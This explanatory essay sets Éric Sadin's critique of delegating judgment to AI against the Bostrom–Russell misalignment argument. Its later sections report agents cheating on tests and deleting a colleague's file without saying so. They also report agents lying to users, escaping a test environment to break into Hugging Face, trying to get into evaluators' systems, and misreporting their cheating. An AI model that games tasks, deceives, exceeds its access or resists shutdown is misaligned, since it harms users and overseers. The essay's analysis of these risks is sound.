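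The year's AI results were not mainly lucky finds of counterexamples either. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong forum user djbinder, looked at the 300 most-discussed open problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. It can be harder to say who had an idea first. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the method for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

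Longo could answer that the new construction meant nothing until mathematicians understood it, but he would then be defining creativity by what happens inside a living being, so nothing a machine produces could count against him. This answer doesn't help Sadin, because his claim is about the text itself. The phrase "language of death" allows no exceptions, though in the Libération interview Sadin spoke only of a tendency to repeat.

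The proofs don't show that a chatbot's condolence letter is original. A checker can reward a correct proof, however strange, but there is no such checker for condolence letters. Sadin may well be right that much everyday chatbot prose is stale, but he is wrong that the way models work makes it so.

### If machines do create

Sadin's greatest fear is that people will stop writing and thinking for themselves. That fear is better founded if chatbots write well and with originality. If they could produce only lifeless language, people with something to say would have a reason to write it themselves.

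The fear rests on a connection between writing and thought. In *The Machine vs. the Word?* (2026), the Graduate Institute's account of a lecture in Lausanne, the speaker argues that language and thought work together and recalls the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's expressions "speaking thought" and "thinking speech". For example, a manager writing a reference for a former employee might realise, while looking for an honest adjective, that she never found him reliable. If a chatbot wrote the letter, she might sign a warm reference without realising this.

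Executives have long had secretaries write for them. An executive who tells a secretary to refuse an invitation politely has already decided to refuse and delegates only the wording. Someone who asks a chatbot "What should I answer?" delegates the decision too. But deciding and wording are hard to separate, because people often change their minds while they look for words, as the manager did. Only experiments can show how much thinking people lose by delegating the wording.

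Sadin worries most about children. He told Sarchman that they will ask why they should go to school or learn grammar if a system can write for them, and Agüero reports the same warning. Teachers can answer that pupils write essays to learn to think, and that a machine's essay, however brilliant, has taught them nothing. But teachers have no good answer if they care only about the finished essay, especially if the machine's is better.

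Researchers now face the same question. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Such papers can be correct and original. The committee still allows authors to use AI but requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work.

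## Radical antihumanism and the human being Sadin defends

The STOC committee's video rule makes sense only if it matters that a person understands a proof, even a correct one. Sadin similarly thinks it matters that people make decisions, even where a machine would make them as well or better. He calls the opposite belief "radical antihumanism", and he subtitled his 2018 book an anatomy of it.

### The premise of human deficiency

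Sadin uses "radical antihumanism" to mean the premise that human beings are fundamentally deficient and that systems should correct or replace them. In *La Silicolonisation du monde*, he lists the human traits that Silicon Valley counts as defects: limited knowledge, beliefs, hesitations, doubts and errors of judgment. Sutherland explains that Sadin regards these same traits as part of what makes someone a free subject. On this view, a woman who hesitates before signing a contract is exercising part of her freedom, and a program that removes her hesitation takes that part away.

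Sadin's clearest example is the self-driving car. In the extract from the 2016 book, he quotes Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's project, as saying the cars can watch hundreds of objects at once and never get tired, irritable or distracted. When some prototypes had accidents, Google pointed out that a person was at the controls. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that human beings have many limits, such as inattention. Sadin remarks that Google thinks of itself as a benefactor of humanity, so antihumanism in his sense requires no ill will towards people.

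Urmson and Brin were right about drivers, though. Tired people do cause crashes, and someone can want to prevent those crashes without having a low opinion of humanity. To get from this particular fault to a general verdict, Sadin argues that AI demotes people in two ways. First, it changes how they see themselves, because they no longer think of judgment as theirs alone. Second, it changes what they do, because a system interprets and decides where they used to act with their own mind, senses and knowledge. Anyone can see the second change in a car without a steering wheel, but the first is a claim about attitudes, and Sadin supports it mostly with remarks by executives and investors.

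Some executives said the opposite. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, predicted in 2016 that creative jobs and jobs dealing with people had a good future, and that machines would seldom replace anyone. Sadin dismissed this as feigned good faith. His argument is hard to refute, because he treats executives who belittle people as sincere and those who praise them as pretending. Still, his suspicion has held up better than LeCun's reassurance, since companies now sell systems that write, draw and compose.

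### Foucault, posthumanism and transhumanism

Philosophers already used the word "antihumanism" in a different sense from Sadin's. In *The Order of Things* (1966), Foucault argued that "man", understood as both the one who knows and the thing known, was a fairly recent invention of European thought. He wagered that it might one day vanish like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. He was writing about a concept, and people would still be able to make decisions if it disappeared.

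Sadin uses Foucault's phrase "the death of Man" in a practical sense, to mean that people give up their powers to systems they have made. Sutherland also notes that Foucault was happy to bet on the death of man, while Sadin mourns it. In his 2025 book, Sadin took a chapter title in the part on work from Foucault's image of man fading like a face drawn in sand. Foucault had written that man would fade, but the French title that L'Échappée announced uses the present tense.

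Posthumanists are scholars who doubt that humans are separate from animals, machines and their surroundings. The American critic N. Katherine Hayles wrote in 1999 that "posthuman" refers to the end of a certain conception of the human, one that fitted at best the few people with enough wealth, power and leisure to think of themselves as autonomous. A posthumanist can oppose automated lending as firmly as Sadin does, but not on the grounds that humans are superior.

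That difference is now the subject of a dispute in France. In June 2025 Franck Cochoy published an essay against Luddism, in which he called it anthropocentric to deny AI an intelligence of the same kind as ours and compared the rejection of AI to other forms of discrimination. Bonanni (2025) replied with an open letter, *Quand les sciences sociales font le service marketing de l'IA* ("When the social sciences do AI's marketing"). Cochoy's argument is aimed at writers like Sadin, who openly defends human exceptionalism.

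Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, come closest to what Sadin attacks. In 2002 the British cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick said that people who refused to merge with machines would become a subspecies, the "chimpanzees of the future". À contretemps used the phrase as the title of its review of Sadin. But transhumanists want to make people more capable. Someone with a memory implant would still decide what to do with the memories, whereas a navigation app chooses the road for the driver without improving the driver's abilities. Sadin tends to blur this distinction. In the introduction published by Caja Negra, he argues that so-called augmentation mutilates people because it stops them from using their faculties.

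### Autonomy, limits and contact with the real

Sadin never sets out his idea of the human being in one place, but its main parts recur from book to book. The first is autonomy of judgment, the ability to reach one's own conclusion and act on it. Responsibility follows from it, because whoever decides has to answer for the decision. D'Addario (2020), reporting on the 2018 book for Página/12, quotes Sadin as saying that the duty to take a position at every moment is a burden as old as humanity and also the "salt of life".

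He adds finitude, meaning that people know little, make mistakes and are easily hurt. He takes from Aristotle the idea that such a vulnerable life is still the best one. He uses "plurality" to mean that people differ, so no single calculation of the best outcome can stand for them all. He also holds that reality always exceeds what anyone can calculate. In a passage quoted in Diálogo Político's *La libertad y la verdad secuestradas por la IA* (2025), he writes that intelligence can't be separated from grasping one's surroundings through all the senses, which no system can fully capture.

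Suppose a woman has to decide whether to move her elderly mother into a care home. She cannot know how her mother will fare there, and her brother disagrees with her. During a visit, she notices something in her mother's expression that no form would record. Whatever she chooses, she will have to face her mother afterwards. A program might accurately predict where her mother would live longer. Sadin's humanism explains why that prediction would not settle the question, but it gives the daughter much less reason to refuse to look at it.

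Sadin admitted in 2016 that European humanism had ended in exploitation and ecological catastrophe, because people confused the infinite power of the mind with a wish to be free of all limits. He wants to keep humanism's promise of emancipation and add what he calls "awareness of the limit". He describes his principles as ethical rather than moral, because he thinks morals vary between traditions while some conditions of well-being are the same for everyone.

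In *La Vie algorithmique* he derives three tasks from this. People should protect basic values, such as individual freedom, privacy and the rule against treating others as instruments, and create good conditions for individual and collective fulfilment. Many technology companies would accept these two tasks. The third is to keep public space and common goods out of private hands.

### What Sadin takes from Arendt

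At the end of his article for Página/12, Sadin (2018) quotes Hannah Arendt's view that judgment is the most political of our mental abilities. Arendt developed the idea after attending Adolf Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem. Eichmann had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and he seemed to her unable to think about what he had done. Drawing on Kant, she distinguished judging from applying a general rule. A person who judges considers a particular case on its own terms, imagines how it looks to other people, and seeks their agreement, which they are free to refuse. For Arendt, judgment is political because it needs other people who see the same thing from different positions.

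Sadin uses this to connect private decisions with democracy. If politics means deciding together through disagreement, citizens who are out of practice at judging will be bad at it, and they will also have less to decide. Claire's loan illustrates Arendt's distinction well. The bank's score applies a general rule to her. The clerk who hears about the hospital and wonders whether the rule fits her case has begun to judge in Arendt's sense.

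Sadin quotes Arendt as saying that judgment at crucial moments can prevent catastrophes, but he leaves out her words "at least for myself". She meant that people who think may avoid becoming accomplices, whatever happens around them, and Sadin turns this into a hope for civilisation.

He also treats judgment mainly as a form of independence, although Arendt's version depends on other people. He therefore misses a good argument about chatbots. A chatbot can give a user an excellent opposing view on request, but the user does not have to live with the chatbot afterwards or win its agreement, so its view is easier to dismiss than that of a brother who objects to the care home.

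### Why privacy is not enough

Sadin's complaint that debates on AI ethics shrink to personal data rests on the concept of negative liberty, popularised by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. People have negative liberty to the extent that nobody interferes with them. The philosopher Russell Blackford notes that the idea goes back at least to nineteenth-century liberals such as Benjamin Constant and John Stuart Mill. Sadin thinks that an ethics built on negative liberty can only protect individuals against abuses of power, so it leads to endless questions about who may see which data. Under this definition of liberty, a man whose data are safe is still free if he does whatever his phone suggests all day, because nobody has interfered with him.

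Sadin proposes other principles, that people should decide freely what they do and that nobody should treat them as merchandise or reduce them to bodies that respond to signals. The first is close to what Berlin called positive liberty, being one's own master. Sadin is scathing about campaigners who stop at privacy, and in a passage D'Addario quotes, he calls their fixation typical of the general selfishness of the age. This is unfair, because privacy law is one of the few tools that have worked, as Amazon's fine in France shows.

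Berlin distrusted positive liberty. He warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "true" selves want can overrule what those people say they want, and call it freedom. His warning applies to an assistant presented as a better judge of its users' needs than they are. It also applies to a philosopher who would ban a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use. To answer Berlin, Sadin would have to show that a ban protects people's ability to choose, rather than just imposing his own view of how they should use it. He could do this most easily for young children, who are still acquiring that ability.

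### Refusal, testimony and the counter-summit

Sadin wrote in 2018 that people should act where they see abuses happen, and that they will not defeat Silicon Valley's utopia by building one of their own. He asks them above all to refuse particular systems that offend their dignity in workplaces, schools and courts. He calls this attitude "active intolerance", a phrase he borrows from Foucault. He also wants them to testify about what such systems do, so that the companies selling them are not the only ones describing them.

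In *Faire sécession* ("To secede", 2021), Sadin extended this to whole ways of living. Yaccar (2023), writing about the Spanish edition, reports that Sadin complains that people have reduced politics to voting and "pathological" outbursts on social media. He wants them to organise their own collectives. Ouellet (2023), in *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d'Éric Sadin*, adds that Sadin would support these groups with public money to "institutionalise the alternative". Ouellet compares the collectives to France's "zones to defend", camps where activists occupy land to block a building project.

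The counter-summit of February 2025 was Sadin's largest attempt at collective testimony. It took place at the Théâtre de la Concorde, about 400 metres from the Grand Palais, where the French presidency was receiving heads of state and technology executives. Sadin organised it with the journalist Éric Barbier of the SNJ, a French journalists' union, according to Le Quotidien de l'Art (2025).

The counter-summit was titled "For a humanism of our time", and an alliance of artists' and authors' unions backed it. According to Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025), its purpose was to open a democratic debate to the trades affected and to show what AI was doing to people's work. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025) announced that about twenty speakers, including teachers, translators, dubbing actors and makers of animated films, would describe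 AI in their daily lives.

These speakers knew things about their jobs that executives at the Grand Palais were unlikely to mention. Their testimony is limited as evidence, because a translator who liked her software had little reason to come. Sadin told Libération that the place was crowded and that the speakers exposed the cynicism of treating human beings as mere entries in the accounts. He also admitted that the excitement soon collapsed like a soufflé.

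For that reason he ended *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* with a practical guide of seven non-negotiable demands and seven kinds of action. He warned that people had two or three years to claim a part in the decisions that concern them before it would be too late. The book's closing call is for Luddism, the cause of the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The contents page of the Spanish edition omits this call and ends with the milder "Our conscience in actions".

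### Declamation and an unreachable ideal

Thibault Le Texier found Sadin more declamatory than argumentative and compared his books to science-fiction essays made from largely unscientific materials. He wrote this in 2014 or 2015, before Sadin's histories of Silicon Valley and AI, which contain more facts and dates. Sutherland answers part of the charge by pointing to Sadin's early warnings about chatbots, but good forecasts don't replace arguments. Sadin also still seldom asks how people use the systems he condemns, although the twenty witnesses in a theatre were a start.

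Sutherland's own main objection is that Sadin measures technology against a person who has never existed, one in full possession of their faculties and master of their fate. By this standard, any technology, institution or policy can count as an obstacle, even a railway timetable. The ideal therefore cannot be used to distinguish harmful systems from harmless ones, or to show that AI is anything new. No act of refusal is ever enough to meet it either, and Sutherland concludes that Sadin's politics becomes a kind of asceticism, in which people endlessly purify themselves of technology.

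Sadin has anticipated some of this. In 2009 he mocked thinkers from Plato to Guy Debord for imagining a human core that history had not corrupted, although Sutherland thinks his later books appeal to the same thing. Andrada-Zurita observes that Sadin grants digital technology a positive side, even if he dwells on the negative one. Sadin could also give up the ideal of perfect autonomy and simply compare situations. Even without a theory of perfect autonomy, we can see that the clerk in Claire's bank would have more room for judgment if there were no quota on exceptions.

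But his latest book makes this defence harder. In its introduction, he traces the "dispossession of ourselves" back to the steam engine and proposes renaming the Industrial Revolution after it. If people have been losing their faculties for two centuries, ChatGPT looks more like the latest stage of that loss than a break in history.

Sébastien Navarro, the reviewer for À contretemps, is mostly sympathetic but thinks Sadin sometimes idealises a "humanist" past. The old chalk-and-blackboard school trained critical minds, he writes, but it also drilled children into accepting an unequal society. At a museum school in Auvergne, he learned that some teachers before the First World War had pupils carry rulers as if they were rifles. Sadin can defend autonomy as a goal without claiming that schools ever achieved it. But he also holds that people lost most of their autonomy long ago, which makes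 it harder for him to argue that AI is taking it away.

### Where judgment comes from

Sutherland also argues that by calling judgment innate, Sadin hides the practices through which people acquire it, such as reading difficult texts and having their work corrected. Bernard Stiegler, who held that humans are technical from the start, would have agreed. Sadin does want schools to teach foundational texts and critical thinking, but he presents this as freeing a faculty that pupils already have.

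Sadin's case against automation would be stronger if he accepted Sutherland's correction. A purely natural gift would survive years of disuse, but a skill that depends on practice disappears if nobody practises it, and the next generation may never acquire it.

In the introduction published by Caja Negra, Sadin insists that the talent of the nightingales in his fable is not innate at all, but a dozen pages later he laments that people are neglecting their "innate gifts".

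### The wish for comfort

Another difficulty is that the nightingales stop singing because staying in the nest is easier. Pizarro Contreras relates Sadin to the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who defined technique as "the effort to save effort" and held that a man without technique would not be a man. If Ortega was right, the wish for comfort is as human as the capacity to judge. Sadin defends a being who wants both, but he never fully explains how the two fit together.

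He gives two explanations of the wish, one of them historical. Industrial workers first gave up their skills to survive. In the twentieth century, people accepted the loss in return for better housing, paid holidays and things to buy, under what Sadin calls a tacit contract. On this account, comfort compensates for the lost skills, and people with more satisfying work might want less comfort. Sadin admires the Victorian designer and socialist William Morris, who hoped that craft would provide such work.

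The other explanation is that technology companies exploit "our lazy nature". The fable supports this explanation because its birds are lazy even though they have never encountered a factory. If people are lazy by nature too, Morris's remedy would do little for them.

Sadin also blames utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham and Mill that the right course is the one that benefits people most. Yet Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) could have helped him. Mill wrote there that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and that anyone who lets the world choose their plan of life needs only an "ape-like" talent for imitation. He was comparing apes to people who let something else choose for them, whereas Warwick's chimpanzees are the people who refuse the machine. Mill's remark also suggests where comfort becomes a problem. A dishwasher saves effort without choosing anything important,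 but a student who lets a chatbot pick her career loses practice in making her own choices.

### Refusal and the state

David Forest, reviewing the 2018 book, objected that Sadin leaves everyone to manage their own affairs and so unintentionally comes close to the anti-political talk of the technology companies. Sadin later proposed collectives that live on public money, which partly addresses this objection because they need a state to fund them. Ouellet notes that Sadin also wants to tax financial transactions and the profits of large companies, starting with the digital giants.

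Ouellet, however, objects that Sadin never analyses the state he relies on and leaves out social classes, as if collectives could form through goodwill alone. He doubts that local groups can stand up to global companies without the nation-state. He also asks how Sadin can rebuild society with people who have already seceded from it, the "tyrant individuals" of his previous book.

Sadin's demand for a ban raises the same problem. He considers faith in regulation naive, but a ban is the strictest form of regulation, and only a legislature can ban generative AI. Perhaps he objects only to rules that make a system acceptable and would welcome laws that keep it out, but he would still need the parliaments he has given up on to pass those laws.

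Sadin may also discourage his readers from acting. He writes in the 2025 introduction that once people give up some of their attributes, they never get them back, except at the margins, through the fierce will of a few individuals or groups. Navarro suspects that he no longer really believes in his own demands. Sadin's claim about lost attributes is too strong, since adults often relearn neglected skills, but a person acting alone has little power. A translator who refuses to correct machine translations may lose the work to a colleague who accepts. A union can refuse on behalf of both, which makes the SNJ's part in the counter-summit more promising than most of what Sadin has written about refusal.

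## Delegated judgment or autonomous goals: two accounts of the danger

Sadin's demand for a ban does not depend on AI malfunctioning. Many warnings about AI start from a system that makes mistakes or pursues an aim nobody gave it, whereas his argument applies just as much to systems that work. It runs through several of his books and comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People and institutions give computer systems the authority to say how things stand.
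2. The findings come with actions attached, so accepting a finding means acting on it.
3. People who routinely act on such findings stop judging for themselves.
4. Judging for oneself is part of being free, and judging together with others is part of politics, however good or bad the results.
5. Therefore even a system that is accurate and does exactly what its owners want does harm.

Only the premise about freedom and politics is moral. It rests on the idea of the human being that Sadin defends against radical antihumanism. The other three premises are empirical, so they could hold for some banks but not others.

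Sadin's claim that people stop judging could mean that they no longer form their own opinions, or that their opinions no longer count, as with the clerk who refused Claire's loan. Either would be enough for his argument, but they need different evidence. Experiments can show whether people stop forming their own opinions when a machine offers them an answer. Finding out whether the clerk's opinion could have changed the decision means examining the bank's quotas and paperwork.

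Sadin compares the loss to the bargain in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where people give up violence to a ruler in return for peace. As Sutherland explains, Sadin thinks people are now giving up their monopoly over reason to an "algorithmic" Leviathan that decides on its own and that nobody can oppose. Sadin thinks the new arrangement, unlike Hobbes's, has only "profitable and utilitarian aims".

However, Sadin's argument supports a weaker conclusion than his rhetoric suggests. A program that finds more cancers but leaves radiologists out of practice does some harm in his sense, yet a hospital might still be right to use it. To justify a ban, he also needs the premise that the loss of judgment outweighs the benefits. He could argue that the losses add up. Following a navigation app doesn't make anyone unfree, but someone who takes a machine's advice on work, money, health and friendship has little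 left to decide. This reading fits the end of his 2018 article, where Sadin says the future of civilisation depends on how far people exercise judgment "in all spheres of society".

### The misalignment argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), made the best-known case for a different danger. They fear misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended. Their argument also has a few simple steps:

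1. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, and training may give a system a slightly different goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, controls resources and prevents others from changing its goal.
3. AI systems may become so capable that people can no longer correct or stop them.
4. Therefore a system could do enormous harm in pursuit of a goal that nobody intended.

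Russell illustrates the difficulty of specifying goals with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. Goals usually leave out most of what people care about. If a hospital tells a system only to shorten its waiting list, the system may send patients home too early because that is the quickest way. Training can go wrong in a similar way. Developers who want working code may reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, but the model may learn to pass the tests by any available means.

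Bostrom calls the second step instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would converge on the same means. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If it can disable the switch without otherwise affecting the task, its chance rises to 95%. A robot that plans toward a goal that doesn't mention the switch would therefore choose to disable it, even with no fear of death. Bostrom adds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a more intelligent robot won't necessarily have better goals.

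All these steps are technical or empirical, and hardly anyone disputes the moral assumption that losing control to such a system would be bad. Critics doubt that trained models have stable goals, or that any system will soon be impossible to correct. The two arguments are therefore open to different objections. Proof that a system does what people want would resolve Bostrom's concern but not Sadin's. Someone who thinks only results matter can reject Sadin's argument and still fear misalignment.

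Pizarro Contreras noted in 2021 that Bostrom's scenarios of an AI taking power go far beyond anything Sadin foresees. He thought Sadin's approach was valuable because Sadin deals with technology that people already use and puts ethical questions to those who build it. It was reasonable to treat the two concerns separately in 2021, when AI takeover was a subject for forecasts and navigation apps were already in wide use.

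### Three imaginary cases

A hypothetical town council consults an AI adviser on every question. The adviser is always right, and the council always follows its advice, including when it recommends closing a school.

Bostrom and Russell would find no misalignment here, provided that "right" means what the residents would want if they understood the consequences. Russell warns that people who leave everything to machines may lose their skills, but he treats this as a problem that remains after alignment succeeds. For Sadin, this council is close to the worst case, because its members no longer have to persuade one another and a resident who objects to the closure has nobody to argue with.

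Sadin could defend his view in two ways. The first is to say that deciding is valuable in itself, even for people who decide badly. But he gives no idea of how much that freedom is worth, and if the adviser's plan for a dangerous junction would save five lives a year, a council that rejected it to keep its own judgment would sacrifice other people's lives. A better defence is that some questions have no right answer until people have discussed them. Whether to close the school depends partly on what families will accept, which they may only discover by arguing about it. If so, nobody could build an adviser that was always right about schools, although one could always be right about which boiler is cheapest to run.

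A misaligned agent could do harm without anyone consulting it. A company might leave a program running overnight to cut its computing bill, and the program might copy itself onto other firms' servers and block every attempt to remove it. For Bostrom and Russell, this is the central case. Sadin's premises concern people who believe a system or act on its findings, and here nobody does either. The company did delegate the decision about how to save money, as Sadin could point out, but the other firms delegated nothing, and they would suffer just as much if everyone at the company had excellent judgment.

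Finally, suppose the council's adviser may be wrong, but must give reasons, and the council can overrule it. Both sides would prefer this arrangement, on different conditions. Sadin would want the councillors to have the time and standing to disagree, unlike Claire's clerk, who could make only two exceptions a month. Russell would want the adviser to give its real reasons, and the council to be able to overrule it even if its goal gave it a motive to prevent that. Meeting one condition would not guarantee the other, since councillors might approve an honest adviser's proposals without reading them, or conscientiously debate a dishonest adviser's excellent arguments and then accept them.

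Russell's own remedy gives him a reason to care about Sadin's condition. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues studied a machine designed to do what a person wants but uncertain what that is. Suppose its plan has a 60% chance of leaving the person 10 points better off and a 40% chance of leaving them 10 points worse off. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points. Waiting for a person who will recognise and stop a bad plan removes the losses and raises the expected value to 6. The machine therefore has a reason to let the person keep control of the off switch.

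The machine's reason to wait for approval depends on the person's judgment. If the person approves every plan, waiting is worth 2 points, the same as acting at once. If waiting also wastes time, the machine does better not to ask. If a society stopped judging, as Sadin fears, it would weaken one of the more promising ways to keep machines under control.

### Agents with access to people's accounts

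A chatbot that only writes text needs someone to act on it, but the personal agents that went on sale in 2026 can act for themselves. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a prompt, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. On 2 December OpenAI extended them from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, and made them available in Europe. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a Dot assigned to keep watch on an internet bill, which can notice a price rise and look for a better deal while the user does something else.

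An agent like this removes most of the gap between a finding and acting on it. A chatbot can tell a woman that she pays too much for her internet, but she still has to call the company, and while waiting on hold she may remember that the cheaper provider was unreliable. With a Dot, she may only have to press an approval button. Keverenge reports that American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a wallet in ChatGPT. The Dot is therefore an adviser that its user can overrule, as long as she reads what she approves.

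The same access also extends what a misaligned system can do. The imaginary program that spread overnight had to break into other people's computers, but a personal agent has its user's permission to enter email and bank accounts. In Sataua (2026), *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, the security researcher Veronica Rivera compared using such an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list".

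Sataua reports that Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent, Muse, sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in late September. Within a day, Muse had agreed on a price with a buyer and given him Robb's home address. The buyer arrived late at night, when Robb was out, and Muse wrote from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that Robb had a standing setting that let Muse answer messages, but he expected to approve any visit separately. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

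Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that, when the story broke, it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used an authorisation it already had. If Muse stayed within its permissions, the visit is a good example of the problem Sadin describes. Robb had unknowingly let a system decide whether a stranger should come to his home. He could have prevented the visit by following the conversation, but he was using Muse so that he wouldn't have to.

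The message about being at home looks like misalignment in either case. Robb had allowed replies, but nothing suggests he wanted false ones. A system that has learned to keep a sale moving might well produce any reply that does so. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* describes another user's complaint, and its headline accuses Muse of lying about what it was doing.

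Correcting an agent afterwards is also harder than switching it off. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the card's whole transaction history within seconds. The user can withdraw access later but can't take back what the agent has already seen.

### Do models follow instructions?

Sadin assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems do what people tell them. Tests in 2026 showed that they often do not. Researchers call it "reward hacking" or "cheating" when a model gets credit for a task by taking a shortcut that the people who set the task did not intend or had forbidden.

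Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table includes further results from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

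| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The best result, 0.8%, is reassuring for someone delegating one task, but less so for a company delegating a million, because that rate would mean 8,000 cases. The true number could be much lower, since real tasks may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios.

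In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis, a researcher at the security company Dreadnode, tested whether models cheat because nobody told them not to. The study gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions, the strictest of which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest version, and four cheated more often after a warning.

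In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that every model it examined on similar exercises had tried to cheat. One exercise was impossible because staff had set it up wrongly. The model working on it wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. When researchers asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some had considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then gone ahead. So even if the adviser must give reasons, those reasons may leave out what the council most needs to know.

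An incident also occurred outside the laboratory in July. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nobody at Hugging Face had asked these agents for advice, which makes them a real, though much less dangerous, counterpart to the imaginary agent that nobody consults.

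### Is this evidence of autonomous goals?

These results support some parts of the misalignment argument better than others. They fit its claim about imperfect training very well, since a model that breaks into a testing system to find an answer seems to have learned to put passing the test ahead of doing the work. The break-ins also look like useful subgoals, because the agents sought access they didn't have in order to reach another goal. But they sought it for one test, and nothing in these cases suggests a lasting plan to keep power.

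The evidence that people can't correct such systems is weaker still. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In five of them, the agent's deception could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But no agent managed to disable its monitors or erase the record of its actions, and METR judged that the agents, based on their observed abilities, were far from able to survive a determined effort to shut them down. Many of the incidents involve models that Anthropic has since replaced, and METR admits that companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents.

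The cheating also doesn't have to come from a goal inside the model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This looks more like office workers copying a colleague who cuts corners than a machine pursuing a secret purpose. It is still misalignment, because nobody wanted the cheating, and it may be harder to stop, because agents that have seen a cheat work can still copy it after the first cheater is caught.

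In a passage from the 2018 book cited by Sutherland, Sadin writes that machines and people do not always pursue the same objectives, and that this discordance may "make the machine creak". He saw the mismatch as an opportunity for human freedom. That made sense for a system that managed a warehouse badly and left its workers room to improvise, but a mismatch gives nobody more freedom when the system is an agent with access to someone's bank account.

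In the same book he worried that people would come to see these technologies as "agents living their own lives" rather than as products of human will. He regarded this as an illusion that makes people trust them too much. Believing that a Dot has a life is still an illusion. But a Dot does act while its user is asleep, and someone who thinks of it only as a tool may check on it too rarely.

Sadin's argument doesn't depend on misaligned machines, so it still stands, but he can no longer dismiss the other danger as science fiction. The tests partly support his case. If models cheat and don't reliably admit it, people who have stopped judging for themselves are giving up their best chance of noticing. Even those who reject his moral premise and care only about results therefore have a reason to keep judging. But the tests also undermine the idea that delegation is the whole problem, since someone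 who followed Sadin's advice and never used a chatbot could still work at a company that suffers what Hugging Face did.

### The reply that people chose this

Sadin could reply that people decided to train models by rewarding passes, to connect them to the internet and to sell them. In the 2018 article he objects to comparing technological change to a tsunami, because artefacts belong to no natural order and are "the product of human action". Pizarro Contreras points to a chapter of *La Silicolonisation du monde* on engineers' responsibility, where Sadin contrasts today's engineers with earlier ones who at least tried to advance civilisation by their own merit.

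The launch of Dots supports him. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI presented the agents less than a day after it had delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The company could hold back one product and release another, so the launch was not inevitable. Gray Swan's figures also support him. Google DeepMind's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with ability, which it took as a sign that training methods matter a great deal. If so, a high rate of cheating results partly from what a developer chose to do or neglect.

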